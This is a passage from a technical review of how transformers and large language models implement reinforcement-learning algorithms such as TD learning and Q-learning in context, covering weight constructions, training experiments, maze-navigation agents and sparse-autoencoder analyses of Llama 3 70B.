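The sums run over the transitions in the context, and δₖ is the TD error of the transition from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ. They call this algorithm weighted softmax TD.

A softmax never gives a transition a weight of exactly zero, so the two-state example holds only approximately. With features (1, 0) and (0, 1), 73% of each state's attention goes to itself and 27% to the other state. The first layer then sets the values to 0.73 and 0.27, which credits S1 with part of the other state's reward. With features three times as long, 99.99% of each state's attention goes to itself, and the values almost match the table.

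The proof that deeper networks approach the true values requires attention to be concentrated in this way, with each state's share of attention for itself above (1 + γ)/2. That threshold is 75% in the example and 95% for a discount of 0.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the share in the two-state example is only 73% and repeating the update still leads to 4/3 and 2/3.

### More steps than layers

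A transformer that performs one TD step per layer can perform only as many steps as it has layers. Language models overcome a similar limit with chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before answering. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version, in which a model with a single linear attention layer generates columns of numbers instead of words.

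The last column of the input contains the current w. The layer outputs a new column containing w after one batch TD step, appends it to the input, and repeats. In the two-state example, with a suitable step size, it would write out (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5) and so on. Xie, Chandra and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each column until it reaches a floor. The floor exists because the context holds only a limited sample of the environment's transitions, so only a longer context lowers it.

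The chain-of-thought version and the transformer of Wang, Blaser and colleagues both run batch TD, but with different weights. In the transformer of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, the attention score measures how similar two states are and the columns pass on TD errors, whereas in the chain-of-thought version the score is the TD error and the columns pass on features. Someone searching the weights for one arrangement would therefore miss the other. The chain-of-thought version's intermediate results are also easy to read, because it writes each w into its output.

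### What training produced

A construction shows only what a transformer could do, so Wang, Blaser and colleagues also trained transformers on randomly generated environments, using TD to update the weights. Unlike algorithm distillation, this training pushed the network towards accurate value estimates without prescribing how to compute them.

The environments were versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem, with random transitions, rewards and four-number features. The transformer had three layers with shared weights, and training could change every entry of P and Q. After training on 4,000 environments, the learned matrices closely matched the constructed ones, up to a scaling factor. In P, the bottom right entry had grown while the others stayed near zero on average. In Q, the diagonal entries of the top left block summed to about −4 and those of the block beside it to about 4,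 as they would for −I and I. The blocks that would have produced residual gradient stayed near zero.

These results are averages over 30 training runs. The researchers also tracked the absolute size of the remaining entries, because stray weights that are positive in some runs and negative in others could cancel out in the average. They had to rescale the matrices before comparing them, because doubling P and halving Q leaves the network's output unchanged.

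Transformers with two, three or four layers all learned the same arrangement. One-layer transformers learned a different one, in which Q has only the −I block. The I block updates the TD errors for use in the next layer, so it has no effect on the output of a one-layer transformer. Training did not produce TD when the transitions or the features were the same in every environment. As in the experiments on memorising tasks, the learning algorithm appeared only when the training tasks were varied enough.

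Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with 30 layers that share their weights and 20,000 training tasks per run. They trained some transformers by TD and others by Monte Carlo, with 20 runs for each method. Both methods produced the TD weights, apart from mild noise. Since the transformers trained by Monte Carlo also learned to run TD, the inner loop does not simply copy the outer loop. On new tasks, the frozen transformers' errors fell as the context grew. The published matrices are averages over the 20 runs, so they don't show how closely each run matched the TD weights.

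The evidence for softmax attention is weaker. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 3,000 versions of Boyan's chain, with five runs. They fixed some weights in advance so the network could not overwrite the features or rewards in its input. The learned value matrix had the expected signs (plus, plus and minus), and the query-key matrix was sharply diagonal in the block that compares features. However, they show the matrices from the point in training when the match was best, so we can't tell from them where training would end up.

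The value matrix began to resemble the constructed one only after the average attention weight from a context entry to itself had reached an intermediate level. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest that the network can learn the TD update only once attention is concentrated enough in this way.

### Why training might lead there

These studies make three separate claims: that some weights implement TD, that these weights minimise the training loss, and that training produces them. The constructions prove the first claim for inputs in the required format.

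Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove the second claim using an unusual loss. For any setting of the weights, they calculate the average change that the outer loop would make and add up the absolute values of its entries. A loss of zero means that training has no average tendency to leave that setting. They prove that the loss for the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers grows, whether the outer loop uses TD or Monte Carlo. Since the loss cannot be negative, the TD weights are a global minimum in the limit.

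A network can have a low value of this loss and still predict badly. If every weight is zero, the output is zero, and it stays zero after a small change to either P or Q alone. The average change is therefore also zero, although the network is useless. The proof avoids this case by fixing one entry of P at 1 and many others at 0. The proof also assumes an idealised context that lists every state once with its average next state.

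The guarantee is also weak at realistic depths. It depends on the product of a prediction error that shrinks like γᴸ and a gradient that may grow like L², where L is the number of layers. With a discount γ of 0.9 and the experiment's 30 layers, γᴸ is 0.04 but L² is 900. The limit therefore cannot explain by itself why the experiments found TD weights, especially with only three layers. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax attention, but it requires the context to become very long before the depth increases. Xie, Chandra and colleagues also prove that their chain-of-thought weights minimise the loss.

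For the third claim, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that once TD training brings a one-layer transformer's weights into a certain set, further training will, on average, keep them there. The set includes the TD weights but also others, and the proof does not show that training ever reaches it. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that training converges on the desired weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. But they trained the transformer to copy the updates of a known algorithm, so their result does not explain why a network that only has to predict values would discover one.

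None of these proofs covers training from random initial weights. The evidence that training leads to TD on its own is experimental, and most of it comes from one research group at the University of Virginia.

### From values to actions

An agent that learns a task has to improve its actions as well as evaluate them. Liang and Lai constructed weights for two algorithms that do both, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA applies the TD update to q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Actor-critic keeps separate numbers for values and action preferences and updates both with the TD error. Each algorithm needs only one linear attention layer, which takes in the current numbers and a record of recent experience and outputs the updated numbers.

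Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, did the same for Q-learning. SARSA uses the value of the next action the agent actually took, while Q-learning uses the value of the best available one:

δ = R + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

Q-learning can therefore improve on the policy that produced its data. The transformer needs two layers. The first uses softmax attention to compare the possible next actions, and the second uses linear attention to perform the update. Because a softmax only approximates the maximum, the first layer takes an average weighted toward better actions. As the temperature τ approaches zero, this average comes closer to choosing the best action, and the limit is Q-learning.

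Mo and colleagues trained this transformer to copy the softened update on 46.4 million random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. The weights that compare actions approached 1/τ, as the construction predicts, and the network's preferred action matched Q-learning's nearly every time. At lower temperatures the learned weights fell short of 1/τ. Lowering the temperature brings the softened maximum closer to an exact one, but in the theory the number of training steps grows as τ⁻⁵ near the solution, so halving the temperature makes training up to 32 times as long.

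Part of the match was built in before training. A fixed mask allowed each transition to attend only to the possible actions in its next state, and all weights outside 16 selected blocks started at zero. Mo and colleagues prove that these weights stay at zero.

Neither of these transformers is an agent in the same sense as RL², because a conventional program turns the network's output into actions, occasionally picks a random action to explore, and returns the results as new context. An RL² agent has to do all of this itself, and its only training signal is reward. Reading TD or Q-learning from the weights of such an agent would be a stronger result than any of these results.

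### Different weights, same algorithm

Mo and colleagues also worked out how much the weights can vary without changing the algorithm. In the simplest version of their transformer, the first layer can multiply the features of the next action by any invertible matrix, and the output stays exactly the same as long as the second layer's weights undo the multiplication. If that matrix were random, the first layer would look meaningless on its own, although the two layers together would still perform Q-learning. Other entries can take any value because they only multiply zeros in the input or the mask blocks them.

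A mismatch with the constructed weights therefore does not rule out the algorithm. A better test multiplies consecutive matrices together so that arbitrary choices cancel out. For linear attention, the relevant products are few enough to list. Softmax layers make this harder because attention weights depend on the input, and the matrices on either side of them do not simply multiply.

A close match is strong evidence in the other direction, but it depends on knowing what each row of the input means. Wang, Blaser and colleagues placed each state in the same column as its successor, with the discount already applied. In the softmax version, the architecture moves values to the previous column, so the network doesn't have to learn this step. The researchers also had a particular algorithm in mind and could work out which weights would implement it. Most agents instead receive raw observations,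 build their own features over many layers, and may use an algorithm that has no name.

### Weight reading in a larger policy

Ordinary neural networks have another obstacle. Many of their layers use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Which weights affect the output then depends on which numbers are negative, and hence on the input. Pearce and colleagues removed this dependence with bilinear layers, which compute two linear functions of the input and multiply them:

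output = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and W and V are weight matrices. Any chosen combination of the outputs is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. A symmetric matrix B can hold those weights, and its eigenvectors fᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ rewrite the sum as

xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ·x)²

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, fᵢ, and λᵢ determines how strongly the match raises or lowers the output. For example, a unit that computes x₁x₂ can be written as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so its output is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. This decomposition comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

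Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied it to reinforcement learning. They took a simplified version of IMPALA, a standard network for learning from images, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones, whose weights are easier to interpret. The bilinear version did about as well as the original on four Procgen games. The network has no recurrent layer or attention over past experience, so it does not learn in context. The study tests whether weight reading works on a policy that maps images to actions.

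In the maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. Oozeer and colleagues first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then split a probe's weights into components and decomposed the preceding bilinear layer with respect to the largest component. The resulting patterns, which they call eigenfilters, show what in that layer's input raises or lowers this component of the probe.

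The strongest positive eigenfilter responded to several things in the maze, but most of all to the cheese. The strongest negative one suppressed responses to the other things but not to the cheese, so together they act as a cheese detector. However, the largest component accounts for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% takes 16 components.

The probe scored nearly 100% at most points in the network, including the first layer. Since the cheese is visible in the image, this reveals little about what the agent learned. Oozeer and colleagues tested which weights matter for behaviour by removing eigenfilters and letting the agent play 20 mazes. The success rate stayed near 100% when they kept only the strongest eigenvector for each action in the last fully connected layer, although many other eigenvectors had sizeable eigenvalues. Without the final convolutional layer,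 the agent still solved the mazes but needed more steps.

They also found that two eigenfilters per output channel were enough to restore full performance. This result was guaranteed, because each channel multiplies two linear functions and the matrix for such a product has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenfilters keeps the whole channel. They also ranked the eigenfilters for removal by size rather than by their connection to the cheese, so the removals do not show that the agent uses the cheese detector to find its way.

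Oozeer and colleagues report "significant challenges" in interpreting the network's units without data. Finding the inputs that most strongly activate an eigenvector did not help much either. The decomposition was most useful for breaking down a concept that a probe had already found in the activations. In the TD transformers, the researchers had chosen what every row of the input meant, so they could name each weight's role from the start. In the maze agent, only the pixels have a known meaning, and the weights of every later layer act on features that arose during training.

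## A transformer that finds its way through new mazes

Oozeer and colleagues' mouse could see the cheese on the screen. An agent that can't see its goal has to remember where it found the reward and work out a route from the parts of the maze it has explored. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to do this in new mazes, then tried to identify its method from its activations and attention.

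Reinforcement-learning theory offers two standard explanations of how the transformer might choose its moves. A model-free network moves towards states with high stored values, so a probe should find those values. A model-based network looks ahead before it acts, so the states along the route should matter when it decides. Fang and Rajan found neither sign in the expected form and concluded that the transformer uses neither method.

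### Training a network to name the best action

The transformer learned through decision-pretraining, the method behind DPT, the model of Lee and colleagues that Chen and colleagues tested for posterior sampling. For each training example, the researchers sample a task and a record D of transitions from it. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. They also pick a query state and look up the best action there, a*. The loss is

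L = −Σⱼ log P(a* | query state, first j transitions of D)

so the network has to name the best action from short records as well as long ones. The record can come from random exploration, because the network learns to predict a* and not the actions in the record. After training, the network either receives a record from a new task or starts with an empty one and fills it with its own episodes.

The outer loop is therefore supervised learning, as in algorithm distillation, but the two methods have different targets. Lee and colleagues compared them in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, with 20 goals absent from training. When the context contained random play with an average total reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. The distilled transformer did worse with random records. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to improve on the policy in its context but not necessarily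 to find the best one.

In another experiment, training covered two of three possible tasks in a room. When tested on the third, DPT received only expert demonstrations of the first two, and it combined parts of them into a path to the new goal. Doing this requires more than copying a successful run, but the result doesn't show how the network joined the parts.

Decision-pretraining requires a good action as the label for every training example. The labels needn't be perfect, since Lee and colleagues got similar results with actions from agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The labels contain no values, routes or intermediate steps, so a network can reach a low loss by any method that produces the right action.

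### The mazes and what the agent could do

Fang and Rajan's transformer has three layers and represents each position in its context with 512 numbers. Its memory tokens are the positions that hold past transitions. One set of tasks uses 5 × 5 grids, and the other uses mazes shaped like binary trees, in which each junction leads to two more. The full tree has seven levels and 127 states, 64 of them dead ends, and the longest trip through it takes 12 steps. Fang and Rajan excluded the full tree from training and used it as a test. The sensory appearance of the states also changes between environments, so the weights can't simply store one map.

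In the grids, the agent earned close to the maximum return once its context contained a single reward. In Fang and Rajan's shortcut tests, it took the shortcut in over 60% of cases, compared with 2% by chance.

Shortcuts look like planning, and earlier studies had inferred planning from this kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues did so tentatively in the two-step task. *Been There, Done That* (2018) used a version of that task with cues linked to earlier attempts. An agent could remember what had followed a cue and either repeat its earlier action or use a model-based strategy, relying on its knowledge of the transitions to reach the same state again.

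*Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020) required agents to reach goals in unfamiliar street networks after observing each connection at most once. With five intersections, an LSTM reached 10.0 goals per episode, agents with a separate memory for past events reached no more than 14.5, and an architecture designed for the task did better than both. High scores there show that an agent can use connections it has barely seen, but not whether it looks ahead along a route when it chooses an action.

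Behaviour can also make a network seem less informed than it is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Other researchers had reconstructed a street map from its moves, and the map was so tangled that they concluded the network had not learned the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in its activations, from which they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network made illegal moves mainly because it sometimes lost track of its position on that map.

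### Looking for stored values

Fang and Rajan first tested the model-free explanation. In the grids, they could decode a value for each state from the network's activations, but it followed the straight-line distance to the reward. The true value depends on the number of steps, because the agent moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically. For example, a cell three places to the left of the reward is three steps away, while a cell two places to the left and two down is four steps away but only 2.83 in a straight line. With a discount of 0.8 per step, their true values are 0.51 and 0.41, but a value based on straight-line distance would be higher for the second cell.

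The two measures agree for most pairs of cells in such a small grid, so a probe can predict value well from a representation of position. A successful probe would be no evidence that the network calculates or compares values. The mismatch on diagonals suggests that the network represents the grid's geometry and that the probe predicts value from that geometry.

In the trees, Fang and Rajan could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward. With a discount of 0.8, their decoder explained 53% of the variance in the true values (r² = 0.53). A decoder can score this well without decoding value farther away, because a few states near the reward account for most of the variance. Suppose the reward is at a dead end of the full tree and every state counts equally. A decoder that gave the correct value for the four states within two steps of the reward, and their average for all the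 others, would reach an r² of about 0.59.

The same arithmetic makes the probe's failure far from the reward less conclusive. In this example, 72 of the 127 states are at least ten steps from the reward, and their values all lie between 0.07 and 0.11. Telling these states apart would do little to reduce the squared error that a probe minimises, but an agent that compares values would still need these small differences to choose the right direction. Probing for the number of steps to the reward, or for the logarithm of the value, would give distant states more influence on the result.

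A single linear probe could also miss a value code if the network encodes value nonlinearly or uses a different direction in its activations for each maze. The network might also represent only which neighbouring state is better, which is enough to choose an action. A more flexible probe would address some of these possibilities, but it rarely helped in Allchin's automaton tasks, and here it might itself compute the distance from the network's record of the maze.

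The evidence therefore counts against a single linear value code that covers the whole tree, but it doesn't rule out every kind of value code. An intervention would give stronger evidence. If changing the decoded value of a neighbouring state didn't affect the agent's choice, the network would probably not be using that value, even close to the reward.

### Looking for a search along the route

To test for model-based planning, Fang and Rajan asked whether, when the network makes a decision, it uses the states between the agent's position and the goal. They used attribution and attention masking.

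Attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output, compared with a baseline input. Fang and Rajan's baseline removed only the actions from the memory tokens and kept the states and rewards, so the method measured how much the recorded actions mattered. The states between the start and the goal got low scores. A network could get the same scores if it used an intermediate state to work out how the maze connects but ignored the action recorded there.

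The network's answer comes from the query token, which reads the memory tokens through attention. Attention masking is an intervention that stops the query from reading selected memories by setting its attention to them to zero. If the network followed the route state by state when it received the query, removing a state on that route should disrupt its answer. Fang and Rajan found that the network could still answer without those intermediate states.

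They masked one state at a time in one layer at a time, so the query could still read about that state in the other two layers. In a grid, it could also use another route. An open 5 × 5 grid has 70 equally short routes between opposite corners, so a network could be searching for a route and still perform almost as well with one cell masked. A tree has only one direct route between two states, so the result there is more informative. Masking all the intermediate states in every layer at once would be a stricter test in both kinds of maze.

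A more basic limitation is that the masks affected only what the query read from memory and left attention between memory tokens intact. If those tokens had already combined their information about the route, the query could use the result without attending to the states along the way.

Another transformer shows why network depth matters. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer network that finds paths in 16-node trees. The network receives a shuffled list of connections, a root and a goal, and must output the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

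The first layer combines the two ends of each connection. In the second layer, the final token attends to the connection leading to the goal, which supplies the goal's parent node. Each later layer uses the parent found by the previous layer to find the node above it, so six layers can trace at most five connections. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed this with causal scrubbing, in which they replaced a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. The replacement should make no difference if the explanation is correct, and performance stayed near 100% for paths of up to five connections.

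Fang and Rajan's transformer has three layers, while a route through its tree can take 12 steps. If the query followed one remembered transition per layer, it would cover at most three steps, too few to search most long routes. Brinkmann and colleagues' network handles longer paths by using other tokens to trace paths up different parts of the tree in parallel, then joining the pieces at the final token. Work done in memory tokens can therefore extend the range of a shallow network, and Fang and Rajan locate much of their transformer's computation in those tokens.

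### A direction in grids

For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the network uses its context to arrange the states in a space that reflects the grid's geometry. It then computes the angle from the query state to the goal using only their positions, without listing the cells between them, and picks an action that points that way. If the goal is to the upper right, for example, both "up" and "right" are good actions.

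The first step would explain why decoded value followed straight-line distance. Fang and Rajan could decode the angle to the goal from the network's activations, which is consistent with the second step. The masking results fit the third step, since the choice of direction did not depend on the intermediate states. The proposed method would also produce shortcuts in an open grid, because an agent that knows the direction to the goal can take a route it has never tried.

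Fang and Rajan did not change the angle inside the network to see whether the agent would turn. So the network might represent direction without using it, or another quantity that varies with direction might control the action. Beckmann and colleagues ran this test on their taxi transformer. They grouped its activations by the compass direction of the goal and found a circular pattern, which they call a goal compass. They could decode the goal's direction from this pattern with a median error of 18.1°.

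They then set the compass to directions they chose. Over the next 12 moves, the taxi followed the chosen direction, and its median deviation was also 18.1°. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant goals. The network therefore uses one mechanism to identify legal moves and another to choose among them.

This makes Fang and Rajan's explanation more plausible. However, the taxi transformer has 48 layers and stores the learned map of one city in its weights, while Fang and Rajan's transformer has to build its map in its activations from the transitions it receives. Applying the same intervention to their transformer would show whether the decoded angle also controls its choices.

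### Marked transitions in trees

Knowing the direction to the goal helps little in a tree, where the right move may at first lead away from it. Fang and Rajan propose that the memory tokens tag the transitions on the critical path, the route from the root to the goal. When the query arrives, the network looks up the transitions that start at the query state and checks whether any of them is tagged.

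A tree with seven states shows why this is enough. The root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. If the reward is at F, the tagged transitions are A→C and C→F. At A or C, the agent takes the tagged transition. From anywhere else, the shortest route begins with a step back towards the root. An agent at E finds no tag and goes to B, finds none there either and goes to A, then follows the tagged transitions to C and F.

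The tags have to start from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why in a related task. Each node has only one parent but can have several children, so only the path up is clear. A network therefore has to find the route from the goal to the root before it can give the route from the root to the goal. In the small tree, the reward at F identifies C→F as useful, which in turn identifies A→C as useful.

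Fang and Rajan support the first step with evidence that the memory tokens carry information about the critical path as well as the raw transitions. For the second, they rely on the tests of which information the query depends on, which indicate that it can choose an action without reading the intermediate states. The tags would also explain why value was hard to decode far from the reward. An agent at E needs to represent only that none of its transitions has a tag, not that the reward is four steps away.

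As with the angle, information about the critical path might be present in the memory tokens without affecting the choice. A researcher could test this directly by moving the tag from A→C to A→B. The agent should then turn towards B whenever it reached A, even though the reward was still recorded at F. A second test would cut the attention between the memory tokens for C→F and A→C while the tags form. If the proposal is right, the agent should then miss the turn at A, even though the query could still read both memories.

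Another way to test whether a model has stored a result is to delete the information it was computed from. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) did this with transformers that had learned to navigate from lists of moves, setting the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to each layer in turn. One model no longer needed these activations by layer 8, so it had already combined the moves into a record of its position. The models trained on shortest paths still depended on the direction tokens.

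After further training on random walks, one of those shortest-path models represented space better and generalised better, but it depended on the direction tokens just as before. A clearer map in the activations therefore does not prove that a model has learned a new algorithm. In Fang and Rajan's tree mazes, deleting the memories of intermediate transitions, both before and after the point when the tags should have formed, would show when the network stops needing those memories.

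### Does preparing an answer count as planning?

Fang and Rajan's conclusion depends on what "model-based" means. If it means searching through intermediate states after the agent receives its query, neither the angle nor the tags qualify. The masking results support this conclusion, though only one state and one layer were masked at a time.

But a planner can also work in advance. Dyna, a long-established family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, uses a model of the environment to update stored values between decisions, so the agent only has to look up the result when it acts. Researchers still call this planning, because the agent uses its knowledge of the transitions to work out consequences it has not experienced.

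Tagging the critical path resembles planning of this kind. The tag on A→C is useful only because C leads to F, so the network has to combine two transitions and a reward. If an agent explored A→C at one time and C→F at another, it would never have received a reward for following the whole route. A simple model-free learner would need more experience to pass the value of F back to A, but the network can make the connection from its record alone.

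The tags also resemble what a model-free learner stores, since each one amounts to a preferred action at a particular state. But according to Fang and Rajan, the network computes the tags from the connections in its context, which is closer to planning than to gradual reinforcement. "Model-based planning done in advance" therefore describes the tree method at least as well as "neither model-free nor model-based" does.

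The grid method is harder to classify because it requires knowledge of how positions relate to one another, which is a kind of model, but doesn't trace the consequences of a series of actions. It succeeds because the network learned in training to rely on the regular geometry of grids. A wall across the direct route would distinguish it from planning, since an agent that followed only the angle would walk into the wall instead of going round it as a planner would.

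Changing a tree maze late in the record would help to show how flexible the prepared answer is. In Lee and colleagues' transformer, each token can attend only to the tokens before it. If Fang and Rajan's memory tokens work the same way, a tag computed early in the record cannot change when a later transition reveals that the reward has moved. The network would have to form new tags in later tokens or avoid using the old ones when it received a query. A planner that searched the maze afresh could use the reward's latest location without having to deal with outdated tags.

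### What the weights could add

Fang and Rajan describe a procedure in which the query looks for transitions that start at the agent's current state. Its activations and attention can show which memories it selects in the mazes they tested. The weights determine the matching rule itself. In the first layer, the attention score between a query x and a memory m depends on

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K m

where W_Q and W_K produce the query and key vectors. The researchers know which parts of a memory hold its starting state, action, next state and reward. Taking the input layer into account, they could therefore check which part of a memory the matrix product compares with the query state.

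The product implements "find transitions that begin here" if it matches the query state with each memory's starting state, or "find transitions that lead here" if it matches the query state with each memory's next state. A similar comparison between two memories would show whether the end of one transition can match the start of another, as the tags require. The weights could also show whether the rule treats all features of a state equally, which would determine how well it works with new sensory appearances.

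Some evidence suggests that maze-solving networks can have readable structure of this sort. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes earlier transformers with embedding layers that had learned the spatial layout of mazes and "adjacency heads" that followed the connections between cells. An embedding layer can store a layout if a cell has the same label in every maze. But in Fang and Rajan's environments the appearance of states changes, so their network needs a rule for matching states rather than a list of neighbours.

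Beyond the first layer, the comparison is harder. Memory tokens there contain combinations of transitions and perhaps tags, in a format the network learned in training. A matrix that compares two such features is hard to interpret until someone has identified them, usually by probing the activations. The weights could then show how one layer writes a tag and whether the next layer reads it. One thing to look for is an operation that recurs in several layers, as "find the parent of this node" does in Brinkmann and colleagues' network.

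Reading the weights could also help predict how the agent would behave in mazes of a different shape. The full test maze was new to the network but was still a tree. Suppose the small example had an extra passage from D to F. The shortest route from D to F would then take one step. An agent that used only tags on the path from the root would find none at D and go back towards the root, reaching F in four steps. This mistake cannot occur in a tree, so neither training on trees nor recording activations in them would expose it.

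Someone who thought of adding the passage could test the agent there without reading any weights. The weights would be more useful for discovering that the test was needed, for example if they showed that the query checked for tags but never for a transition that led straight to the reward. Ordinary data can easily hide a weakness, as it did with the taxi transformer. Beckmann and colleagues traced many of its errors to rides that had already lasted at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from the goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of its normal data but 5.4% of the test that exposed the errors.

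## Language models that learn from rewards in their prompt

A large language model is a transformer trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers don't usually train it on trials of repeated episodes, the way Duan and colleagues trained their RL² agents. But if a user writes past actions and rewards into the prompt, the model's next attempts may improve even though its weights stay fixed. The model might have learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm from text alone, or it might be copying whatever worked before, or copying its past attempts more or less regardless of how well they worked.

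### Features that resemble TD errors

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of TD learning inside the open model Llama 3 70B. They gave it three text-based tasks. In one, a two-step task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to receive points. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' version, neither the transitions nor the rewards were random. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. Llama earned significantly more than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed roughly at chance.

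Words like "left" and "apple" don't reveal which route scores highest, so Llama must have used the points. But a model could usually succeed just by copying the highest-scoring episode in its prompt. There are only four routes, so seven random episodes include the best one with probability 1 − (3/4)⁷, or about 87%.

Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning, which passes the value of the second choice back to the first, scored 2,729. A "myopic" version that learns only from immediate rewards scored 2,864. A repetition model, which predicts that Llama will pick whatever it has picked most often in that state, scored 5,745, worse than random guessing. A repetition model with an adjustable strength could match guessing by setting the strength to zero, so this one was probably too rigid to be a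 useful comparison. The difference between Q-learning and the myopic model is small for each choice. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability of 0.55 and the myopic model 0.54. The comparison did not include a Bayesian learner or the rule "copy the best episode so far".

To look inside, the researchers used the residual stream, the running vector to which each of Llama's 80 blocks adds its output. For each token it contains 8,192 numbers. They recorded it at the token just before each choice and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for every block and task, with the loss

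‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁²

where h is the recorded vector, ĥ its reconstruction and z the activations of the autoencoder's features. The second term pushes most features to zero, and only a few dozen per block ended up varying at all. For the two-step task, the training data included runs in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, because such changes produce large TD errors. The researchers then compared each feature with the TD errors of a Q-learning model.

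| Task | What Llama had to do | Correlation with TD error | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Choose for itself | 0.58, for one feature in block 34 | Significantly lower returns, and choices less like Q-learning |
| 5 × 5 grid | Predict a Q-learning agent's moves | At least 0.75, for four features from block 40 onwards | Significantly worse predictions |
| Graph | Predict the next item in a random walk | 0.60, for one feature in block 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

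In the grid task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents, which received +1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. It predicted their moves less well when the rewards in the record were random, so it was using the rewards and not just continuing a familiar sequence of moves. Swapping the signs of the rewards hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards did, perhaps because the goal still had a different reward from everywhere else. Since Llama was predicting another learner's moves, its features may have represented that learner's errors and not a learning process of its own.

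The graph task had no rewards. The items formed three groups of five, and each item had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. TD learning can still apply, because it can estimate how often the walk will visit each item in future, with later visits discounted. These estimates are called the successor representation. Llama's features correlated more strongly with it (up to 0.62) than with a plain table of transition probabilities (0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the TD errors for the successor representation than with a measure of surprise at each transition (at most 0.18).

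The comparison with surprise may be biased towards TD learning. Unlike the surprise measure, the TD error for an item includes a term that is 1 when the walk is at that item and 0 otherwise. If the estimates start at zero, this term is the whole error at first, so a feature that only identifies the current item will correlate with the error.

### What the correlation leaves open

A feature with a correlation of 0.58 shares about a third of its variance with the TD error. A feature that tracks something else could also correlate this well with the TD error. Suppose a route always gives 9 points. At the researchers' learning rate of 0.1, the errors at its last step are 9, 8.1, 7.29, and so on. The first error equals the reward, so a feature that tracks reward would match the error early on. The later errors shrink with repetition, as would a feature that tracks how unfamiliar the latest outcome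 is. Representing unfamiliarity would be useful to a language model, because unfamiliar text is harder to predict.

The runs with a change halfway help distinguish TD errors from rewards. A reward stays high for as long as the route yields it, whereas the TD error jumps at the change and then fades. The feature in block 34 jumped at similar points. However, surprise also jumps when something changes. It rises whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, while a TD error should turn negative when the outcome is worse. Only the graph task tested TD errors against surprise, and none of its outcomes were better or worse than expected.

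The researchers also smoothed the TD error in these comparisons. In the two-step task, they averaged it over the last four transitions, a number they chose because it fitted Llama's behaviour and activations well. In the other tasks, they averaged it over the whole history.

The interventions show more than the correlations do. In the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues replaced Llama's residual stream in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the TD feature set to zero. This made Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with TD error did not, so the reconstruction itself was not the cause. However, a feature that is hardly ever active would also pass this control, so a better control would use a feature as strongly active as the TD feature. When they set the TD feature to −10, the features in later blocks correlated much less with Q-values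 and TD errors, so later computation depends on this feature.

If Llama has just picked left, raising an error signal should make left more likely in later episodes, and lowering it should make left less likely. Wang and colleagues produced these effects in their model of the prefrontal cortex, but they had supplied the error as an input. Demircan and colleagues did not test for them in Llama. They also acknowledge that nobody knows which attention heads or other components compute the feature, whereas the weights of the small TD transformers show where the subtraction happens.

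*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses TD learning to train a probe that finds "value neurons", which encode how much reward a model can expect. This is evidence that language models represent value, but not that they compute TD errors.

### Rewards or past attempts?

Two behavioural studies disagree about how much the rewards matter. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) claims that reinforcement learning emerges when a language model reads its own earlier attempts with a numerical reward next to each. The prompts also contain an instruction to try something completely different or to aim for a higher reward. In one version these instructions alternate, and in another the model chooses which to follow.

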